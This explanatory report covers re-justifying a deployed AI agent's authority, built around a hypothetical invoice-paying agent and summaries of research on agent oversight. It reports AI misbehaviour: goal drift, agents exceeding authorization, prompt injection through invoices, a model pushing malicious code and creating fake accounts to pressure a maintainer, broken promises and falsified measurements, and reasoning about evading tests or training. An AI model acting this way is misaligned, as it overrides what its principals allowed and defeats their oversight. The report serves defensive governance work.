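# How often a deployed AI agent's granted authority should be re-justified

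## What it means to grant an agent authority and to justify it again

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that acts through other software, such as by reading records, changing settings, sending messages or paying bills. Its granted authority is everything that people have permitted it to do on their behalf. The reasons for granting that authority can stop holding while the authority stays in force. Re-justification means checking whether those reasons still hold, with removal of the authority as a real possible outcome. Companies have long done something similar for their employees' accounts, called access review.

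The comparison with employees is limited. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that an employee may be formally allowed to do something and still hold back because it looks wrong in the circumstances or could get them fired. Much of the restraint that seems to come from access permissions actually comes from professional duty and supervision. An agent has no career to lose, and its employer cannot count on it to notice when a permission has stopped making sense, so the employer has to rely more on the permission itself and on whoever keeps it current.

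### How an agent comes to hold authority

Authority starts with a principal, the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that answers for the grant. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies the word "principal" to five layers: the human user, the deploying organisation, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools. It too treats the human at the top as the source of legitimate authority.

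The agent then needs its own identity, meaning an account or identifier that services can tell apart from its owner's. *Back to the Future*, a post by two staff members of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says people commonly give the agent their own password instead. It considers this a bad practice because nobody can then tell from the logs whether the person or the agent acted. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, also say that an agent should have its own identity, and add that it should act only under a delegation from a user.

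The principal attaches entitlements to that identity. An entitlement is one specific permission, such as reading one mailbox, and is the unit that a reviewer later approves or removes. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines an approval, by contrast, as an explicit yes to a sensitive operation or to a wider grant. Standing authority is authority that an agent holds all the time, whether or not a task needs it.

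The last item is the credential, which is the key, token or certificate that the agent presents when it calls a service. Some credentials carry very little information. An API key, for example, is a string of characters that works for anyone who has a copy. A token issued under OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one program act for a user, can carry limits on what it covers and how long it lasts. But as Surapani and colleagues note, a scope such as "send email" doesn't specify the recipient or the task. Ibrahim and Li observe that a token's contents stay fixed once a server has issued it. The token therefore keeps its original terms even if the person who thought them right changes their mind.

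### An invented example: the invoice agent

A hypothetical manufacturing company uses an agent in its accounts department to pay supplier invoices of up to $5,000 and edit supplier records. The company is the principal, and its head of accounts payable is accountable for the agent day to day. The agent holds four entitlements.

| Entitlement | Why the company granted it |
|---|---|
| Read invoices in the accounts mailbox | The agent cannot pay an invoice it cannot read |
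| Read purchase orders and delivery notes | It has to match each invoice to goods that the company ordered and received |
| Pay invoices of up to $5,000 | Small invoices took up most of the clerks' time, and in a trial the agent handled them as accurately as the clerks did |
| Edit supplier records, including bank details | The company moved to new accounting software, and many records came across with errors that make payments bounce |

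The reason for letting the agent pay small invoices may hold for years, but the reason for letting it edit supplier records ends when someone corrects the last bad record. After that, the agent can still edit the records but no longer needs to. The editing permission is also the riskier of the two, because an agent that can change a supplier's bank details and then pay that supplier can send money to any account.

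Another weakness of the $5,000 limit is that it caps each payment but not the total. An agent could stay within it and still pay a hundred invoices of $4,900, which come to $490,000. Zhou and Zhang describe the same gap with an example in which a user wants one item, but two purchasing agents, each limited to one, buy two in total.

### The five claims in a justification

Consent at the start does not settle the matter for good. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with software that acts inside a user's online accounts, treats a delegation as valid only while it rests on the account holder's continuing authorization. For an organisation, what has to continue is a set of claims, all of them true at the same time:

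- the task still exists;
- the agent does it well enough;
- the agent pursues the aim that its principal gave it;
- the damage it could do is acceptable;
- someone answers for it.

Checking whether the task still exists is nearly trivial for the supplier records, since it only requires seeing whether any bad records are left. Other tasks change partway through. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) describe a coding agent that moves from editing and testing to publishing its changes on a remote server. The model and the tools stay the same, but the next action has larger consequences. They call the general problem of when an existing grant survives a change in the agent or its task "authorization continuity".

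Zhang and Zhang warn against treating evidence that an agent does its job well as evidence that it pursues the right aim. A good record suggests that an agent will use its authority effectively, but it does not establish that the agent can resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. After ten thousand correct payments, the invoice agent might still obey an instruction in the next invoice to update the supplier's bank details. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a user asks an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox, one message contains a request for a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent that has a valid credential.

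The aim can also go wrong without an attacker. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, point to reward misspecification, where designers train a system on an incomplete statement of what they want. An invoice agent whose developers rewarded it for clearing the queue quickly might learn to approve doubtful matches.

Acceptable damage depends partly on the agent's limits, whether the harm can be undone, and how much loss the principal can bear. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on irreversible acts, such as a financial trade, than on drafts. The loss a principal can bear can change overnight even if the agent does not change. A company that has just lost its largest customer may no longer be able to absorb a misdirected $5,000 payment.

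Microsoft's identity system, Entra, requires each agent to have at least one sponsor, a human accountable for decisions about the agent's access and eventual retirement. Owners, a separate role, handle the technical side. If a sponsor leaves the organisation, the system transfers the role to that person's manager. This keeps someone formally accountable, but it cannot ensure that the manager knows what the agent does or would have granted it the same authority, so the accountability may be only formal.

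Each claim needs evidence, and Shajari distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that applies to the present situation. In Shajari's example, operators test a trading agent under certain assumptions about market volatility, and a severe disruption then breaks those assumptions. The test results are still valid, and the model and its credentials haven't changed, but the results no longer support letting the agent trade unsupervised. The invoice agent's trial results would likewise stop applying if the company bought a foreign subsidiary whose invoices came in another language and currency.

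Records made when the authority was granted may not help much here. Surapani and colleagues list what an organisation should establish when it sets up an agent, including an owner, a business purpose, the permitted tools and a risk class. These entries cover the agent's task, the damage it could do and who is accountable for it. The list does not include how well the agent performed or why anyone believed it would pursue the right aim, so a reviewer who wanted to check either one a year later would have no baseline.

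### What re-justification is not

It is easy to mistake several routine operations for re-justification, because each of them involves a check of some kind.

Authentication establishes who is calling, not whether the caller's authority is still justified. Suppose the clean-up of supplier records ended in spring, and in autumn the agent presents a valid certificate and changes a bank account number. The accounting system has identified the agent correctly, but the reason for its access ended months ago. The opposite can also happen. The head of accounts payable examines the agent's payment authority on Monday and finds every claim sound. On Tuesday a thief uses a copied API key, so the grant is justified but the caller is not the agent.

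Renewal extends a credential. The company could give the invoice agent a one-hour token and have a server replace it automatically each time it expires. Over a year, the server could renew the token 8,760 times without anyone asking why the agent has access. The short life limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, but not how long an unjustified grant survives. Surapani and colleagues note that a token can outlast its task or expire halfway through work that everybody still wants done.

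Tomašev and colleagues define monitoring as the systematic observation, measurement and verification of a delegated task's state, progress and outcomes. Monitoring supplies evidence for re-justification, mostly about competence. But an unused permission produces nothing to observe, so a monitor that compares payments with purchase orders could show a faultless month without revealing that the agent does not need its permission to edit supplier records. An alarm also does not always mean that a justification has failed. For example, payments may triple at the end of the financial year, and trigger an alarm, only because invoices have tripled too.

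Revocation ends authority before it would have expired. It can result from re-justification, but it can also happen without it. After a leak, for example, a security team may cancel every key in the company, including keys for grants that nobody doubts. The harder case is when a review rightly ends in a "no" but the revocation does not fully take effect. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a controller that cancels a task and revokes the token. The local process exits, but a queue elsewhere has already accepted a message that a remote worker can still act on. In their tests, an action already on the schedule went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only cut off the authority at its source. The action failed when the service carrying it out also had a barrier against work under the old authority. The invoice agent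 would present the same problem if the company revoked its token on Thursday, after the bank had accepted a batch of payments for Friday.

Exposure is the time between when the justification for an agent's authority fails and when that authority actually ends. A review can shorten it only if someone notices the failure and the revocation then applies to everything the agent has started.

### What starts a check, and what happens when nobody answers

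Periodic recertification happens on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed since the last review. For example, the head of accounts payable might receive a list of the agent's four entitlements every quarter and approve or deny each one.

Under just-in-time elevation, a request for access prompts a new justification. The agent holds little or no standing authority and requests more when a task requires it, either for that one task or for a short time. In Microsoft's demonstration, the agent's sponsor must approve each request, which must include a business justification. Tomašev and colleagues would reserve just-in-time elevation for high-stakes work and let agents keep standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse.

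With short-lived credentials, the trigger is expiry. The credential stops working after minutes, hours or days unless a server reissues it, and the reissue is a natural time to check whether the grant still makes sense. Designers decide separately whether to include that check, as the hourly token shows.

All three arrangements need a rule for what happens when nobody makes a decision. The head of accounts payable may be on leave during the week of the review, or may not know what one of the entries on the list is for. In Microsoft's *Create access reviews for groups and apps*, the administrator chooses in advance what happens when a reviewer does not respond: leave access unchanged, remove it, approve it, or follow the system's recommendation. According to Microsoft's instructions for reviewers, answering "Don't know" leaves the access in place. Time-limited access for agents, by contrast,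 lapses if the sponsor does nothing. Microsoft's system notifies the sponsor as the end date approaches, and the sponsor can request an extension, which can trigger a new round of approval. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* warns that permissions an administrator grants directly, outside this process, persist indefinitely.

The default outcome of a missed review can matter more than the interval between reviews. If authority continues by default, a quarterly review that nobody completes has the same effect on the invoice agent as no review. If authority lapses by default, the agent stops paying suppliers, even if its authority was still justified. Removing authority that is still justified is called a false revocation. It is harmful, but people notice it quickly because suppliers call about missing payments. Unneeded authority, such as permission to edit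 records the agent has no need to edit, is harder to notice because nobody calls to complain about it.

Letting authority expire by default does not guarantee that anyone will think about whether to renew it, either. The NIST post warns of consent fatigue, in which people who see too many requests click "allow" to keep the work moving. Asking more often can therefore make each approval less meaningful.

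The company has no settled standard to follow. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) was still soliciting comments in November 2026 for its project *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which uses "SI", for super intelligence, where most people write AI. The company has to decide for itself how often to ask again whether the invoice agent should hold each of its four entitlements, who should ask, and what evidence should be enough for a yes. The reviewer could be a sponsor with many other duties, a separate approver, or an automated overseer, meaning a program that reviews the agent's authority or actions. In deciding what counts as evidence, the company has to consider Zhang and Zhang's argument that results an agent can produce itself should never raise the upper bound on its authority.

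## How the reasons for a grant go out of date

Drift is a change, after the grant, in something that made the grant reasonable: the need for the authority, or the agent's competence, goals or environment. Different kinds of drift show up in different evidence. For example, a count of faulty supplier records will not reveal that the agent has started paying invoices it should question.

| Drift in | Example for the invoice agent | What would reveal it | How fast it moves |
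|---|---|---|---|
| Need | A clerk corrects the last faulty supplier record | A count of faulty records; a permission that the agent no longer uses | In an instant, often after months of work |
| Competence | The vendor replaces the model, and the new one mistakes credit notes for invoices | The original trial, run again with some new invoices added | Overnight, at a change of model, prompt or settings |
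| Goals | The agent treats an empty queue as the aim and pays doubtful matches | A comparison of its actions with its instructions; a reading of its memory | Within one session, over weeks through its memory, or at a model update |
| Environment | The accounting software gains new functions, fraudsters target the company's suppliers, or the sponsor leaves | Change logs, fraud reports, staff lists | Anything from minutes to years |

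Disuse suggests that a permission is no longer needed, but doesn't prove it. An agent may need a permission only for an annual audit and leave it unused for the other eleven months. Use doesn't prove need either, since an agent may keep tidying supplier records long after anyone wanted it to.

Some changes seem to belong in two rows. For example, if the company buys a foreign subsidiary, the agent gets worse at its job even though it hasn't changed. It makes sense to sort such cases by where the change happened, because someone could have noticed it there. In this example, the purchase would have been on the board's agenda months before the agent misread its first invoice.

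### Why an unexpired token can outlive its task

Surapani and colleagues use the term "authorization decay" for what happens to a permission as circumstances move on: authority that was valid at one point becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous. Among the causes they list are a finished task, a change in the user's instructions, an object that has become more sensitive, and a corrupted context. (The context is the text that a model has in front of it when it chooses its next action.)

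The simplest of these cases is a finished task. Suppose a server issues the invoice agent a token at nine in the morning, good for eight hours, so that it can correct the last twelve supplier records. The agent finishes at 9:40, but the token works until five because the server set the expiry time in advance, based on a guess at how long the job might take, and isn't told when the job is done. For seven hours and twenty minutes, the agent can change any supplier's bank details even though it no longer has a reason to. If an invoice with hidden instructions arrives at noon, the agent still has the access it needs to follow them.

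A thirty-minute token would expire with a few records still to correct. Surapani and colleagues point out that the system may then reauthorize the agent without reconstructing what the authority was for.

They would have the system track the expiry time, the lifetime of the task, the times of the approval and the last policy check, the state of the work, and how many times the agent has used the authority. A call that is proper as the first step of a task may be improper as the fiftieth, after the agent has passed parts of the work to other agents. Some of these conditions are easy to enforce. If each record needs one edit, a token limited to twelve edits would have stopped working at 9:40.

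Their causes of decay do not include an agent getting worse at its work. However, they separately list a change of model or prompt as an event that should trigger revocation, so the omission may only reflect how they defined decay.

Changes in an agent's environment can also expand its authority, even if nobody has changed the grant. Surapani and colleagues call this tool-set drift. An agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments, or a tool's operator may change what the tool does, so the agent can do more although its own code is the same. They want any new tool, altered tool description or handover to a sub-agent to require fresh approval or a narrower scope. For the invoice agent, a spring release of the accounting software might let anyone with permission to edit supplier records create suppliers as well. The agent could then invent a supplier and pay it.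 A reviewer who compared this quarter's list of entitlements with last quarter's would miss the change, because both lists would have the same four lines.

### Goals can slip within one session

An agent usually receives its goal in a few lines of the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers place ahead of everything else. It then reads emails, tool results and its own earlier replies, which soon become much longer than those few lines. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents keep pursuing their original goal. They put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in charge of a simulated investment fund, and told each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step of the simulation represented a quarter's trading. Emails from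 unhappy stakeholders and news of more successful rivals put pressure on the agent to pursue the other goal, but none of these messages contained an instruction to switch.

The experimenters measured drift as the drop in the share of its budget that an agent put into stocks that suited its goal when it came under pressure. An agent that puts in 80% without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift and 1 is the maximum. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ran from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents with the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents with the emissions goal. Greater capability did not prevent drift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both scored above 0.9 with the profit goal, while the two smaller models scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Most of the drift disappeared when a few extra sentences told the agent that the stated goal was its only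 goal and that it should completely ignore the other.

Those sentences were not enough in another version, where the agent first pursued profit as a temporary means and had to return to cutting emissions once the fund met a target. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift in its purchases in all 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Across the models, agents drifted more in what they failed to sell than in what they bought.

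The invoice agent could fail in the same way. In December the head of accounts payable tells it to pay invoices first and check them later, until the backlog clears. In January the agent goes back to checking new invoices before paying them, but it never checks the doubtful ones it has already paid. A reviewer who sampled only January's payments would find nothing wrong.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a meaningless message of the same length, and drift fell sharply in nearly every case. They then kept the phase but replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense, and drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. The agents seemed to be copying their own earlier behaviour. The researchers treat this as only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If this explanation is right, hours and tokens are poor measures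 of goal drift, and a reviewer should look instead at how much off-goal behaviour has accumulated in the context.

By March 2026, newer models had mostly stopped failing the basic test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the trading simulation with a more explicit prompt on GPT-4o mini and on newer models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Qwen family. Over 30 steps of pressure, every model except GPT-4o mini scored zero for goal drift, apart from minor fluctuations.

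Then they had the newer models take over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before acting typically identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. In a harder variant, where the record included a temporary phase of 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero within ten steps. The others invested new money correctly but kept the old holdings, much as the older models had. Most models recovered far better in a second simulation, about prioritizing patients in an emergency room, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

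This matters for a company that swaps in a better model halfway through a job, because the new model takes over the old one's transcript. Changing the instructions midway may not work either. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps to reverse the goal, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new one. A quick test of obedience also did not predict which models would resist drift. Qwen3-235B did comparatively well when the system prompt and the user openly contradicted each other, but was among the models most prone to inherit drift. Starting a fresh session after any change of model or instructions would at least remove the old transcript from the context.

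### Permissions that exist only in the agent's memory

Long-running agents keep notes from one session to the next, including notes on what they may and may not do, so starting a new session doesn't clear everything. In February 2026, software condensed an email agent's context and dropped its owner's instruction to ask before acting. The agent then deleted more than two hundred messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

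Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, cite that incident and measure how often such errors arise without an attacker. They prepared histories of organisations in which approvers grant, narrow and withdraw permissions amid ordinary business messages. One model, the writer, turned each history into notes. Another, the executor, decided from the notes alone whether to carry out a request. A hidden ledger recorded what the approvers had actually allowed.

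One case resembles the invoice agent's work. A buyer may spend up to $6,000 with a caterer on lunches and coffee, and an approver later limits this to lunches. Then a record in the company's business software lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments, though the record can't grant any authority. The writer copies that category into its notes, and the executor places a $6,000 order for reception refreshments.

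When the writers could read a whole history at once, the executors carried out about 1% of the unauthorized requests. A long-running agent has to update its notes as events arrive. When the writers worked this way and kept the notes in a structured format, the rate averaged 27.7% across procurement, cybersecurity and finance. The notes falsely showed permission for up to 45.4% of unauthorized requests, and where they did, the executors acted on it in 99.0% of trials. When the experimenters replaced the faulty notes with correct ones and changed nothing else, the executors took one unauthorized action in 390 trials. A better-behaved executor would not have helped, because the executors were following notes that no longer matched what the approvers had said.

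Some of the errors came from repetition. In a set of procurement histories that differed only in how often someone restated a superseded permission, the notes falsely showed permission for 0.5% of unauthorized requests with no restatements and 17.5% with two. Other errors came from updates that failed to save, which left withdrawn permissions in the notes. When the experimenters added the agent's action log to the history, the writers also created 171 permission records that cited only that log, compared with 4 in a control with neutral messages. Zhang and Zhang's argument against letting self-produced results widen an agent's authority applies directly to such records.

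Rebuilding the notes from the full history after every three blocks of events cut the average rate of unauthorized actions to 4.3%, but the timing mattered a great deal. In a small procurement test, the rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading message and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. This shows on a small scale why the review interval matters, since the rebuild restored the correct permissions but two updates were enough to corrupt them again.

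The histories are synthetic, and a real payment system would catch some of these errors. If the bank enforces the $5,000 limit, the limit holds even if the agent's notes get it wrong. But suppose the company has told the agent to have a clerk phone the supplier before it changes any bank details, and that rule exists only as an instruction. If the rule drops out of the notes, nothing else enforces it. The agent's entitlement to edit supplier records stays the same, so a reviewer would have to read the notes to discover that the rule is missing.

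### Overstepping on the first day

An agent that exceeds its authority has not necessarily drifted. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that agents also overstep on short tasks with no history behind them. They collected 44 documented cases of agents that went beyond what their users had asked for, and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, a test for completion and a list of actions outside the user's authorization. They ran four models in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) at low and high reasoning effort, 6,864 runs in all. The agent took a forbidden action in 19.2% of runs.

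In one task, the user asked for the current quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace, but Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file there. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs that completed the task, so completing a task does not show that an agent stayed within its authority. Extra reasoning hardly changed the rate of overstepping. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led agents to overstep more often than malicious injections did (23.5% against 17.6%). Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% when they did not, but this is a correlation, and agents that ask may simply be more careful.

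Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authorization in one of them. That goes further than their evidence, because they built the tasks from known failures, added a source of pressure to each, and deliberately left the forbidden action technically possible. The rate would probably be lower for everyday invoices. Each run also had a five-minute deadline, so the benchmark cannot show whether the rate climbs over weeks of work. A reviewer can use the benchmark as a baseline. If the company never measured how often the invoice agent overstepped in its first week, it cannot tell whether ten incidents in the fortieth week are a change.

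### A new model overnight

Companies mostly rent their models, and a vendor or an IT department can replace one over a weekend. All the results from the original trial then describe a system that is no longer in use.

A new model can behave better than the old one. GPT-5-mini held its goal under pressure that made GPT-4o mini drift from its own. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 deceived at lower rates than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-5 still broke explicit promises never to use forbidden tools and submitted falsified measurements to auditors. Without testing, a company that relied on such a promise from the old model would have no more reason to rely on it from the new one.

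A switch can also make an agent worse. In the authorization benchmark, three models each completed about 95% of tasks, while Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 83.1%. At its high-effort setting, 22% of that model's runs hit a 35-step limit, mostly with the task unfinished, because the agent kept exploring. An administrator who raised the reasoning effort to improve accuracy could end up with more unfinished tasks instead. The harness also matters, since GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 18.9% in a third.

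Even a change to the prompt can reduce unauthorized actions in one domain and increase them in another. When Cerruti and colleagues told their writers to record only permissions that an authorized approver had granted, unauthorized actions fell from 26.6% to 8.5% in procurement but rose from 10.5% to 20.4% in cybersecurity, where the instruction led to more failed updates. These laboratory comparisons indicate how large a jump can be, but not how often a routine upgrade causes one.

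A more capable model can also weaken the justification for a grant. The company accepted the $5,000 limit partly because the agent it tested didn't try to get around it. A more capable successor might split a $9,000 invoice that is holding up the queue into two payments, each under the limit. The accuracy figures would still look excellent, so a review should follow an update whether or not the new model scores better.

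### When nothing has drifted

Suppose the invoice agent has worked for nine months when a supplier threatens to stop deliveries unless the company pays by evening, and the agent pays without a delivery note. The model is the same, and its notes and instructions are in order. It would very likely have done this on its first day if a supplier had made the same threat, so this is not drift. The claim that the agent pursues the right aim was false when the company accepted it, and the company has been exposed since it granted the authority. If the original trial included no threatening suppliers, repeating it every month would have produced nine clean results and left the company just as exposed.

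A serious real case followed this pattern in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

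Those 43 runs show how easily a check can miss a problem. If each run independently has a 9 in 43 chance of going wrong, a tester has a 79% chance of seeing no failure in one run and about a 31% chance of seeing none in five. More runs would solve this, but only if the task includes the temptation.

Asking an agent about its intentions doesn't reliably show what it will do. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the model's own summary of its work from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue, in a simulation with no internet access, or asked it about the situation. After about four additions, on average, the model more often than not answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When allowed to continue, it still attacked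 in every sample with sixteen additions, and in 3 of 25 when they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Six of the seven models they tested frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The invoice agent could similarly give good answers in an annual interview about payment rules and still break those rules in its work.

Whether this was drift is debatable. Mythos 5 had been working for some time and convinced itself, often on weak evidence, that the maintainer was a fictional part of the exercise, which could be described as its goal drifting within a session. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they could not test this without details of the training. If so, the weakness was present at release and the long task exposed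 it. This seems the better explanation, since several other models did the same.

A clean result on a second check can also mislead. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, never attacked in these experiments, but Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement may come from its greater awareness that someone might be testing it. Højmark and Newman (2026) describe a related pattern in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a paper from the research organisation Apollo Research. In behavioural tests that did not mention training, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that its actions might feed into training and shape what later models do. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and pursue those goals afterwards. Højmark and Newman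 therefore want evaluators to look for such reasoning throughout training, not only in the finished model. Their evidence concerns training rather than access reviews, but an agent that could recognise a review would pose the same problem.

It helps to check somewhere that earlier checks did not cover. UK AISI's *Incident Report* recounts that the UK incident came to light because a security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases of Claude models breaking into real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts, so repeating it on the same ones would have found only those three cases. A fourth, from January 2026, surfaced in August when staff were assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then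 widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

A company can sometimes tell drift from a late discovery by giving the new case to the old version of the agent. If the version that passed the trial also pays the threatening supplier, the trial was too narrow, and the company should widen the trial before running it more often. If the old version doesn't pay, something has changed since the trial. The comparison works only if the company kept the old prompt, notes and settings, and the vendor still offers the old model.

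### Drift rates in real deployments

Nobody has measured how often the reasons for a deployed agent's authority fail. The units used in the experiments are trading quarters, tokens and blocks of messages, none of which can be converted into days in an accounts department. The authorization benchmark is based on 44 real incidents, but people chose to report these, and nobody knows how many delegations went without incident. Calculating the right review interval requires a drift rate, so for now each organisation has to estimate its own rate.

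The estimate is easier for some kinds of drift than for others. The company can count how many entitlements are unneeded at each review, and it can rerun its invoice trial after every model change and log the difference. The estimate is much harder for goals, because failures may be rare and one company has few agents to observe. If an agent's goals slipped at random moments, three times a year on average, about one year in twenty would still pass without a slip. A first year without one therefore does not rule out a rate that high.

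## How long misused authority lasts: evidence from insider-threat studies

No drift rates are available for AI agents, so the nearest evidence about how long misused authority lasts comes from studies of people. Researchers have studied thousands of cases of fraud or espionage by insiders, who are people with current or past legitimate access to an organisation's systems or secrets. These studies show how long misuse continued in organisations that already held audits, and who eventually noticed it. They can't determine how often an invoice agent should be reviewed, because it differs from a dishonest accountant in important ways.

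### Why exposure matters more than the interval

Exposure is the time from when the justification for authority fails until that authority ends. The review interval affects exposure because the authority continues until the next review, and for another full interval each time a reviewer misses the failure. But a short interval doesn't guarantee a short exposure.

Suppose a clerk corrects the last faulty supplier record on 10 January, and the company reviews the invoice agent's permissions at the end of each quarter. The head of accounts payable approves the list in March and June without asking about the records, notices the unneeded permission at the end of September, and has the IT department remove it on 7 October. The agent has kept the permission almost nine months too long, despite the quarterly reviews. In a company that reviews permissions only once a year, the clerk might tell the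 IT department on 10 January that the job is finished, and the agent would keep the permission only a few hours too long.

The company with quarterly reviews would seem the more careful of the two to an overseer who looked only at the interval. Monthly reviews might have shortened its exposure, but if they led the head of accounts payable to skim each list, the permission could have lasted just as long.

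Exposure is a length of time, so it doesn't measure damage. One afternoon of unneeded access to bank details could cost the company far more than nine months of unneeded access to purchase orders.

### Three collections of cases

Researchers at CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, analysed US Secret Service files on 67 insider frauds, mostly at banks and other financial firms (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012, *Insider Threat Study*). All the cases dated from 2005 or later, and all but one ended in a conviction.

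*Occupational Fraud 2026* is the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. It covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Each respondent described the largest insider fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses published sources to compare 209 Americans who spied or committed related offences, such as leaking secrets.

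| Source | From hiring to first misuse | From first misuse to discovery | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings and colleagues | Over 5 years on average | Almost 32 months on average | Audits, in 41% of the cases where the method is known |
| ACFE | 55% of culprits had worked there for five years or less at the time of the fraud | 12 months (median); 14 for false billing | Tips 43%, internal audit 15%, management review 13% |
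| Herbig | Some spies were working for a foreign service before they had access to secrets | As long as 30 years; but authorities stopped a quarter of those who began after 1989 before they passed anything on | Varied; an FBI sting in one of the longest cases |

The average of almost 32 months is based on the 47 frauds for which Cummings and colleagues had a full timeline, and it may be too high. They also report averages of 33 months for 31 managers and 18 months for 30 other employees, or about 26 months overall. ACFE's figure is lower partly because it is a median, which a few very long frauds hardly affect. A third of ACFE's cases were discovered within six months, and those cases had a median loss of $40,000. The 5% that lasted more than five years had a median loss of $1,115,000.

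These studies all measure duration from the first known misuse, which can come long after the exposure began. An employee might change departments, keep an old permission for six years and then abuse it for another year. The studies would record one year, although the employer had been exposed for seven. Cummings and colleagues say privileges often build up this way over years of employment without anyone examining them closely.

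### The years before the first misuse

Among ACFE's cases, 64% of the employers had run a background check when they hired the culprit, and 88% of those checks raised no concerns. The checks may have kept other thieves out, but a clean check evidently does little to predict what someone will do years later. The invoice agent's original trial has the same limitation.

A good record can also make an employer less vigilant. Cummings and colleagues describe a "trust trap", in which an organisation switches off controls and grants more privileges to a manager because of years of loyal service. The organisation then sees less of what the manager is doing, and so trusts the manager even more. In ACFE's data, people with more than ten years' service caused a median loss of $200,000, against $50,000 for people in their first year. Seniority probably explains part of that difference. The company could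 fall into the same trap with the invoice agent if, after a year of correct payments, it raised the $5,000 limit and stopped sampling the agent's work.

Some spies are already working for a foreign government when they are hired. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Rita Velazquez in 1983, while she was a graduate student. According to Herbig, she worked for a series of US government agencies from 1989 to 2002. She also recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes, who became the top specialist on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency and reported to Havana for 17 years. Cuban intelligence told another recruit, Kendall Myers, to look for a job with access to secrets, and he found one at the State Department. A reviewer who asked what had changed since these people started work would have found nothing, because their loyalties were the same on the first day.

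Taking access away didn't always end the harm either. Herbig lists 62 offenders who had no security clearance when they began offending. Ten of them used secrets they remembered from earlier jobs, and two had kept documents to sell. The invoice agent could retain information in a similar way, for example by copying suppliers' bank details into its notes. The company would then have to delete the notes as well as revoke the agent's permission to read the records.

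### Who noticed

In ACFE's survey, tips exposed far more frauds than formal reviews did. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. External auditors checked the financial statements of 83% of the organisations but exposed no more than 3% of the frauds. These audits also serve other purposes, so the low figure is weaker evidence against them than it seems. But an access review can also miss fraud if the reviewer compares the invoice agent's entitlements with its job description without looking at any payments.

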